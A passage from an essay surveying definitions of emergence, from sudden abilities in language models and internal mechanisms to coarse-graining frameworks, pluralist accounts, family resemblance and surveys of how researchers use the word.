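They also trained a network to calculate 16 output bits, each the parity of three input bits. The network learned in jumps, each occurring when it found the right inputs for one output. When the researchers steered its attention towards the right inputs from the start, it learned smoothly and almost immediately. Parity is purely synergistic, so attending to only two of the three inputs gives no information about the answer, which may be why partial progress brought so little improvement.

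But a sudden improvement can come from gradual internal changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it can solve new ones. Nanda and colleagues studied networks learning arithmetic on a clock face and found that the mechanism for solving new problems grew gradually while performance on them stayed flat. Performance jumped when this mechanism took over and the memorised answers faded. In another study, many attention heads changed gradually, but their combined effect appeared suddenly.

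Whether an ability appears suddenly also depends on the network's design. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses how a network learns to copy an earlier token. The loss drops abruptly at a certain point with the usual formula for attention, but falls continuously with a simplified, linear one. Two networks can therefore acquire a similar ability, one suddenly and one gradually, and it would be odd to call the ability emergent in only one of them.

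### Three other uses of the word

Many AI researchers call an ability emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Krakauer and colleagues list numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning among the examples. This usage resembles Chalmers's idea that an emergent property wasn't among the designer's goals, and it has little to do with suddenness. The parity network learned in jumps even though researchers trained it on that task. Berti and colleagues describe work showing that models form a rough internal plan of an entire answer before they write it. Nobody trained them to do this, but the plans are already detectable in models with 1.5 billion parameters and improve only slightly with size.

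It is also unclear what counts as explicit training. A model that learns to predict text from the internet will see many sums, even if nobody set out to teach it addition. Lu and colleagues, also described by Berti and colleagues, found that older models did little better than guessing on nearly all of 22 tasks unless the prompt included examples. They concluded that the abilities came from in-context learning, which means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and so weren't truly emergent. But if large models can learn this way and small ones can't, in-context learning is itself emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition.

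Others use "emergent" to mean that an ability was unexpected, which has the same problems as defining emergence by surprise.

A stricter use comes from complexity science. Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, requires global order to arise from a process that meets four conditions:

- What happens at each position depends only on a neighbourhood of fixed size.
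- Every position follows the same rule.
- Nothing outside the system coordinates the process.
- All positions update at the same time.

To show that such a system can learn something useful, Zichao Wei trained a cellular automaton to recognise whether an arithmetic expression was well formed. The only feedback was whether its answer was right. The training expressions had at most 12 symbols, but the automaton also correctly classified expressions of 1,000 symbols without nested brackets. Its grid developed a pattern similar to the chart produced by a standard method for analysing grammar.

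Gliders meet these conditions, but ordinary language models don't, because attention connects tokens that are far apart. Taken literally, the conditions also exclude magnets and flocks, since atoms and birds don't all update at the same time. All Life, Bedau's rule under which every cell comes alive after one step, also meets them if a completely full grid counts as order.

### A simpler description inside the network

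Krakauer and colleagues think that most of the debate about sudden jumps is about the wrong evidence, because test scores can't show that an ability is emergent, whether they rise smoothly or suddenly. To show that, researchers would have to find a small number of coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour without reference to individual parameters. This is the criterion that a simpler description must predict the system, applied to neural networks.

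They say that people typically use the word "emergence" when at least some of these five conditions hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, produces a new organisation with a new description.
- **Compression:** the system uses compressed internal representations to become more accurate or efficient.
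- **Novel bases:** the system develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- **Generalisation:** abilities that the system acquires on one task help it with different tasks.

Only criticality involves a sudden change, and even then the change has to bring a new organisation with it.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, many simple parts follow simple rules and produce complex structure. A quartz crystal, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are bonded, and nobody designed or trained it to do so. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, absorb structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model individually, so an impressive ability may just reflect what the training put in. Krakauer and colleagues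 therefore ask for evidence about the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

One of Krakauer and colleagues' candidates for emergence in a network involves no increase in size. Researchers trained a model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. This representation would describe the network much more simply than its parameters do. But Krakauer and colleagues point out that a later study found something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and that there was only weak evidence that the model used its representation of the board to choose moves.

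This criterion excludes the warning light and the unfinished program. It includes fluids, which don't need to change suddenly to qualify. It works least well for engineered systems. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that every engineered system has to ignore irrelevant microscopic details, so a calculator also has a simpler description that predicts what it will do. They explain that because someone designed these systems, people rarely call them emergent.

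Training a network falls somewhere between designing it by hand and leaving it to organise itself. Krakauer and colleagues write that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. But they accept flocking as an example of knowledge-in emergence, even though evolution shaped how each bird responds to its neighbours. By the same reasoning, training alone shouldn't rule out emergence in networks.

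Berti and colleagues turn the criterion into three practical questions: whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether we can ignore the individual parameters once we know the mechanism's state. Baherwani and colleagues' results suggest that the answer to the first two is yes for a few simple tasks in small models. Their results leave the third question open because the imposed attention patterns still relied on the rest of the network.

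Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of larger models, in which Yukang Yang and colleagues studied tasks such as recognising that two series of words both follow the pattern ABA. In models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they found attention heads that represented positions in the pattern the same way whatever the words were. Four smaller and older models lacked reliable versions of these heads and did poorly on the task. This is the kind of internal change that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, but researchers have not yet looked for such a change behind most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

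### In defence of the looser usage

Wei and colleagues' definition is useful because anyone can apply it with a set of test questions, without knowing how a network works. It also addresses a practical concern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that if a slightly larger model can have a dangerous ability that a smaller one lacks, testing the smaller one provides limited reassurance. This is true whether the larger model is organised differently or is only slightly more reliable at each step. A long set of instructions works only if every step is right, so the exact-match score may be the one that matters.

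The definition is also well established. McKenzie reports that researchers had cited the 2022 paper more than 5,500 times within four years, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines emergent abilities by their sudden appearance as models grow. McKenzie instead defines emergence by novelty, which would include many of these abilities, since a large model can do things that a small one can't. But suddenness has no special importance in this definition. Every ability that training produces is new compared with a network with random parameters, which can't add at all.

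The looser usage of "emergent" is a problem when people draw conclusions from the word itself. Wei and colleagues also call these jumps phase transitions, which suggests that something inside the network has changed, as it does in a cooling magnet, but a graph of scores doesn't show that. Calling the jumps "sudden" or "hard to predict" would give the same warning without making a claim about the inside of the model.

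### Emergent ability and emergent intelligence

In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues concluded that language models had at best shown emergent capabilities, not emergent intelligence. By intelligence they mean solving a wide range of problems with a few compact concepts that are easy to adapt. The inverse square law is one such concept, because physicists use it for gravity, light and sound. They compared language models to calculators, which have outperformed people at arithmetic for decades without being intelligent, and saw little reason to expect more of language models.

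The comparison with calculators understates what language models can do. Berti and colleagues report that the OpenAI model o3 scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, outperforming human experts. Nobody programmed a language model with a method for each of these questions, whereas a calculator carries out methods its designers built in.

But Krakauer and colleagues' own standard concerns how a system reaches its answers, so high scores don't settle the question. A network could answer correctly using either a few reusable concepts or a vast number of special cases.

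The attention heads that Yukang Yang and colleagues found are more relevant evidence, because a head that represents a pattern the same way regardless of the words looks like a small reusable concept. But Yang's team studied only three kinds of reasoning task, so we can't conclude that models solve most problems this way. Krakauer and colleagues were also judging the models of 2025, and researchers would have to look inside newer ones to find out whether that judgement still holds.

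## Could one definition fit every case?

Wei et al. look for a jump in ability between model sizes, while Krakauer et al. look for a simpler description inside the network, so they could study the same language model and disagree about whether its abilities are emergent. A single definition that fitted every case would end such disagreements, and some researchers are still trying to write one. Others accept several definitions, treat emergence as a loose family of similar cases, or want to stop using the word.

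### A definition with blanks

The latest attempt at a single definition leaves part of it open. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, dated November 2026, Kaiwei Liu and Jiang Zhang start from the fact that several theories make the same kind of comparison. Each one coarse-grains a detailed description of a system and checks whether something has improved. For Shalizi and Moore it is predictive efficiency, and for Hoel it is effective information. Liu and Zhang let the researcher choose. A coarse-graining then produces emergence if it meets three conditions:

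- It is admissible, meaning that it belongs to a class of coarse-grainings that the researcher allows.
- It is nontrivial, meaning that it does more than rename things or change the coordinates.
- It improves the chosen attribute.

If Q is the coarse-graining and P the attribute, the definition is

Emergence_P(Q) ⟺ Adm(Q) ∧ Nontrivial(Q) ∧ Lift_P(Q)

where ⟺ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". Liu and Zhang also require Q to be a functor, a map that preserves the way steps combine. If the detailed description has a step from a to b and another from b to c, coarse-graining the combined step must give the same result as combining the two coarse-grained steps.

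One of their examples has nothing to do with change over time. They take an irregular polygon with 81 vertices, divide the vertices into nine groups of nine neighbours, and replace each group with its average position. This leaves a polygon with nine vertices. They then measure how far each polygon is from the nearest shape with rotational symmetry and from the nearest one with mirror symmetry. Smaller distances mean more symmetry, and both have to shrink for the coarse-graining to qualify. They apply the same averaging to two different polygons:

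| Polygon and type of symmetry | Distance with 81 vertices | Distance with 9 vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly even polygon, rotational | 1.652 | 0.826 |
| Fairly even polygon, mirror | 0.546 | 0.076 |
| Less even polygon, rotational | 7.163 | 7.843 |
| Less even polygon, mirror | 0.531 | 0.042 |

Symmetry emerges from the first polygon but not from the second, whose rotational distance grows. Yet the second gains more mirror symmetry than the first. Its mirror distance shrinks to about a thirteenth of its original value, compared with a seventh for the first. Liu and Zhang point out that the second polygon would also have qualified if they had chosen mirror symmetry alone.

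Liu and Zhang also take two networks of 450 points and merge each community into a single point, leaving nine points in each network. They measure how short the paths between points are, what share of the possible links exist, and how often a point's neighbours are linked to each other. In one network, all three measures rise, and the share of links goes from 2% to 75%. In the other, the communities form a ring, and all three fall. A ring of nine points has only 9 of the 36 possible links, and no point's neighbours are linked to each other. But in the merged networks, a link joins two communities rather than two individuals. Liu and Zhang accept that merging changes what the measures mean, so a rise doesn't show that communication within the network is easier.

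Leaving the attribute open shows that some disputes aren't contradictions. When two shuffled heaps had equally many arrangements, grouping the arrangements by weight raised Hoel's revised score but not the effective information. So weight is emergent relative to the score but not relative to effective information, and both claims are true. But the framework provides no way to decide which attribute matters when someone asks whether a heap's weight is emergent, so the conflict moves from the definition to the choice of attribute.

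Liu and Zhang warn that, without independent reasons for these choices, the criterion may show only that "a preferred description scores better by a preferred measure". They recommend justifying the attribute and the admissible coarse-grainings before looking for a favourable one. This would prevent researchers from picking whichever attribute gives the result they want, but two researchers could still justify different attributes in advance. Researchers also have to use admissibility to rule out degenerate cases, such as putting every state into a single group.

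Some definitions, such as Broad's criterion and the surprise criterion, also don't fit into the blanks because they don't depend on whether a description improves. Liu and Zhang say that they don't cover every criterion and that meeting their own doesn't establish strong emergence, so we can't use the framework to determine whether consciousness is emergent in Chalmers's sense. Bonabeau and Dessalles had a similar aim when they used the idea of detection to bring together two apparently incompatible definitions.

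### More than one kind of emergence

In *Emergence: A pluralist approach*, Onnis (2023) argues that we shouldn't expect one detailed definition to work, because emergent phenomena differ too much. She compares three cases that other philosophers have proposed.

The first is the decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Unlike a radioactive nucleus, which decays by shedding some of its parts, a muon has no parts and turns into other particles, such as an electron and neutrinos. Paul Humphreys calls this transformational emergence, in which a fundamental element of one domain becomes a different kind of thing that belongs to another domain.

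Free will is Wilson's example of strong emergence. On this view, a person's power to choose freely depends on their physical state at that moment, but no physical state has this power itself. Wilson also saw reasons to class consciousness as only weakly emergent, so even defenders of strong emergence disagree about their best example.

The third case is the division of labour in ant colonies, which Onnis takes from the philosopher Sandra Mitchell. Some workers forage while others repair the nest or tend the larvae, and the number doing each job changes when rain gets in or food runs short. No ant assigns the tasks. The division of labour results from ants responding to their neighbours and surroundings, and the colony's organisation in turn limits what each ant does.

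| Case | What the emergent thing depends on | Does that basis remain? | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon decay | An earlier particle | No | Properties outside the earlier particle's domain |
| Free will | A physical state at the same moment | Yes | A fundamental power |
| Division of labour | Continuing interactions between ants and with their surroundings | Yes | Order that no single ant has |

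All three cases involve dependence and novelty, but these words mean something different in each row. Onnis concludes that emergence has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. She proposes defining it by an open cluster of properties, including novelty, autonomy, irreducibility and causal efficacy. An emergent phenomenon has some of these properties but need not have any particular one, and scientists may add others to the cluster. She models this on Richard Boyd's theory of biological kinds, whose members usually share a set of properties although some members lack a few. On this view, the many definitions reflect variety in nature rather than confusion among philosophers.

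We would learn very little about muons or ants from a definition broad enough to cover both. But the argument relies on all three cases being emergent, and Wilson denies this of muon decay, which she regards as ordinary causation between things at the same level. I find it hard to see how we could settle that without a definition. Most of the literature is about wholes that go beyond their parts, and muon decay can't be a case of that because a muon has no parts.

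A cluster account also has to explain why the properties occur together. In Boyd's theory, causal mechanisms explain this for biological kinds. Common descent, for instance, helps explain why animals with feathers also have beaks. Onnis acknowledges in a note that emergence may sometimes lack such a mechanism but leaves the problem for later, so we don't yet know why these properties belong on one list.

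Mitchell's wider position, integrative pluralism, faces a related objection. According to *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026), Miłkowski argued in 2024 that the position is unstable because scientists must coordinate their different explanations into a coherent whole, which seems to require the unification that pluralists resist. The paper itself holds that this tension can be removed.

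Some uses of the word are so different that they would be hard to fit into even an open cluster. Berger (2026), in *Emergence in dynamical systems*, measures emergence by how many probability distributions we need to describe, to a given precision, the long-run behaviour of most of a system's possible histories. A pendulum with friction needs only one, because it always ends up hanging still. Without friction, each size of swing needs its own, so ten times the precision takes roughly ten times as many. Berger calls emergence high only when the number grows faster than any power of the precision. This measure is clear and useful, but it has little to do with why people call a flock emergent.

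### The kinds that complexity scientists use

A pluralist can still ask which kinds of emergence matter. Christen and Franklin, in *The Concept of Emergence in Complexity Science*, sort seven kinds by whether they are coherent and whether they challenge reductionism:

| Kind of emergence | What it involves | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenological | Behaviour that surprises us until we look closely | Chaotic attractors | Trivial |
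| Epistemic | Reducible behaviour that a higher-level theory describes more briefly | Thermodynamics | Trivial |
| Macroproperties | Organisation that shapes how a system goes on organising itself | A chemical reaction that forms patterns | Interesting |
| Theoretical | Laws that apply only once there is enough structure | Evolution | Interesting |
| Weak causal | Wholes that influence their parts within the lower-level laws | Social systems | Interesting |
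| Strong causal | Wholes that change what their parts can do | Telekinesis, with a question mark | Incomprehensible |
| Mystic | Properties that we have to accept without understanding them | Vitalism | Incomprehensible |

They had classed the epistemic kind of emergence as trivial, but then found that much of what complexity scientists call emergent belongs to it. The three kinds they found interesting didn't seem to be the ones researchers were using.

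One of their examples is a simulation by Mitchel Resnick in which termites wander at random among wood chips. A termite without a chip picks up the first one it meets, and a termite with a chip puts it down when it meets another chip. After 20,000 steps, 2,000 scattered chips have formed large piles, although no rule mentions piles. The piles form because termites put chips down only where there are chips already, so they can remove a pile completely but don't start one on empty ground. Researchers call the piles emergent and also explain them entirely by the rules for single termites.

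This result is a problem for anyone who wants to use emergence to refute reductionism. It is less of a problem for scientists, because "trivial" here mainly means that a concept doesn't challenge reductionism. A higher-level theory such as thermodynamics can be reducible and still be very useful.

### A family of similar cases

After trying six definitions, Chalmers concluded that emergence, like most psychological concepts, is probably best understood as a family resemblance concept, and that each of his definitions might play some role. Christen and Franklin consider a similar possibility for cellular automata, where researchers may have a few good examples in mind, such as gliders, and call a new pattern emergent if it is similar enough to them. But Christen and Franklin couldn't rule out that strict conditions exist and nobody has found them yet.

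This would explain why people agree about flocks but argue about temperature. A flock has many of the features that definitions are based on, while temperature has only some. It would also explain why counterexamples are easy to find, since any definition based on one feature will miss cases that resemble the standard examples in other ways.

The difficulty is deciding how much similarity is enough. Suppose we give one point for each of these features:

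- The parts lack the property.
- The parts influence one another in producing it.
- Nobody arranged for it.
- A simple macro description predicts it, at least roughly.

A flock scores four. The temperature of an ideal gas scores three because the gas's molecules don't interact, and an XOR gate scores three because it fails only the condition about design. The weight of a natural heap scores two, and a sorted deck scores one. So the XOR gate, which Chalmers dismissed at once, ties with the temperature of an ideal gas, which people seriously debate. Giving design more weight would break the tie, but we would be choosing the weights to produce the verdicts we already had.

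A vague similarity to flocks won't help researchers much when they disagree about whether a new case, such as an ability in a language model, is emergent. Defenders of family resemblance can reply, correctly, that nobody adds up points to decide whether chess is a game, but we rarely need to argue about that.

### Definitions as tools

Bedau goes further and doubts that there is a single, specific and useful everyday concept of emergence. If there isn't, collecting intuitions about decks of cards is a poor way to find a definition. He cites Peter Strawson's distinction between descriptive metaphysics, which describes how we already think, and revisionary metaphysics, which proposes a better way to think. His own project may be revisionary, and he allows that different concepts of emergence could be useful for different problems.

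Bedau favours weak emergence because it captures something distinctive about what complexity science explains. He rejects strong emergence as scientifically irrelevant, not as incoherent. He says nearly all attempts to find scientific evidence for it return to one explanation of consciousness that Roger Sperry proposed more than thirty years earlier.

The quantum gravity paper *Spacetime from Entanglement* (2026) is an example of choosing a definition for a purpose. It assesses physicists' claims that spacetime emerges from something more basic, so it has to define "emerges". It adopts an account by the philosopher Karen Crowther because it fits how physicists seem to use the word, for a kind of explanation that reduces one thing to another, and because it keeps emergence distinct from reduction by requiring novelty. Broad's definition would have been a bad choice here, because any successful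 derivation of spacetime would then have shown that spacetime isn't emergent.

Judging definitions by their usefulness makes them harder to refute. If someone objects that the exact arrangement of slime in 2-2 Life isn't what people mean by emergence, Bedau can answer that he never claimed to match what people mean. But the more a definition departs from ordinary usage, the less reason there is to call what it defines "emergence", since readers will bring their own associations to the word whatever the author stipulates. And because a physicist and a biologist may need different definitions, this approach is likely to produce several.

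### Giving up the word

The remaining option is to stop saying "emergence" and name the property we mean. John Heil (2025) gives a good reason for this in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, where he compares emergence with causation. Philosophers disagree about what causation is, but hardly anyone doubts that it occurs, and uncontroversial examples keep the rival accounts on the same subject. Heil argues that rival accounts of emergence, by contrast, seem to describe entirely different phenomena.

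This is somewhat overstated, because most writers agree about gliders, flocks and the weight of a heap. But it fits the extreme cases well, since muon decay, free will and Berger's count of probability distributions have no obvious subject in common.

A more specific term can also make a claim easier to test. In *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Rogers (2023) restates the claim that language models have emergent properties as the claim that they generalise beyond their training data. Rogers argued that nobody had established this or had a method for doing so. Whether or not that is still true, researchers can investigate the restated claim by comparing what a model does with what it was trained on, but they can't investigate the original claim in the same way until someone defines "emergent".

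We could do the same elsewhere. We could say that a magnet's atoms line up because each responds to its neighbours, and that nobody knows how to find the fate of the R pentomino without running the game, instead of calling the magnet or the pentomino's fate emergent. We would lose little, and Yudkowsky's objection to using "emergence" as an explanation would not apply to either statement.

If we gave up the word "emergence", we would lose a name for the general question of how a whole can depend completely on its parts and still deserve its own description. That question connects work on magnets, ant colonies and minds. Without a shared term, a physicist who reads only about "alignment" may never come across a biologist's work on "task allocation". Giving up the word also wouldn't settle any of the substantive disputes. Chalmers and his critics, for example, would still disagree about whether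 the facts about consciousness follow from the physical facts.

### How people use the word

All four answers depend partly on what people call emergent, and there is very little evidence about that. The closest thing to a direct study is a 2002 survey that Christen and Franklin emailed to people at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity science. They received replies from 32 of the 60 students at its summer school and 6 of 50 researchers.

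More than 60% of each group counted consciousness, self-organisation, agent-based models, cellular automata and attractors in nonlinear systems as emergent. The students split almost evenly over whether emergent things are already reducible to the lower level, will be one day, or never will be. Most respondents thought the concept was important, but 15% of the students and 33% of the researchers called it a buzzword to avoid. Some respondents, 22% of the students and 16% of the researchers, called it a filler term to replace once we understand the thing in question.

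Christen and Franklin warn that the sample isn't representative and that they hadn't tested whether the questions were clear. With six researchers, 33% is two people. They also report that 62% of the researchers thought emergence required downward causation, which is impossible with six people. The published results include no case we would expect people to reject as emergent, such as the weight of a heap, so they can't show what people would exclude.

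A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes related work on how people make sense of clouds, traffic jams and flocks. It mattered to them whether the system contained people or animals, and whether those people or animals seemed to control what they did. None of the main definitions includes either feature. But the project did not study whether people call such systems emergent.

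Researchers have done better with other disputed words. In *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers about what "intelligence" means and found most agreement on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes two studies of how ordinary people use the word "art". One varied whether someone had made an object intentionally, whether it had aesthetic value and whether institutions recognised it. Its results suggested that people treat art as an open concept, without a fixed set of necessary conditions.

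Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of "emergence". *What is emergence, after all?* uses Google Books to show that the word became more common between 1900 and 2022, but we can't tell from such counts what writers meant by it. When Chalmers says that calling a COBOL program emergent feels wrong, or McKenzie sees nothing novel in a liquid, they are reporting their own intuitions. Most of the verdicts on the ten test cases are also based only on personal intuition.
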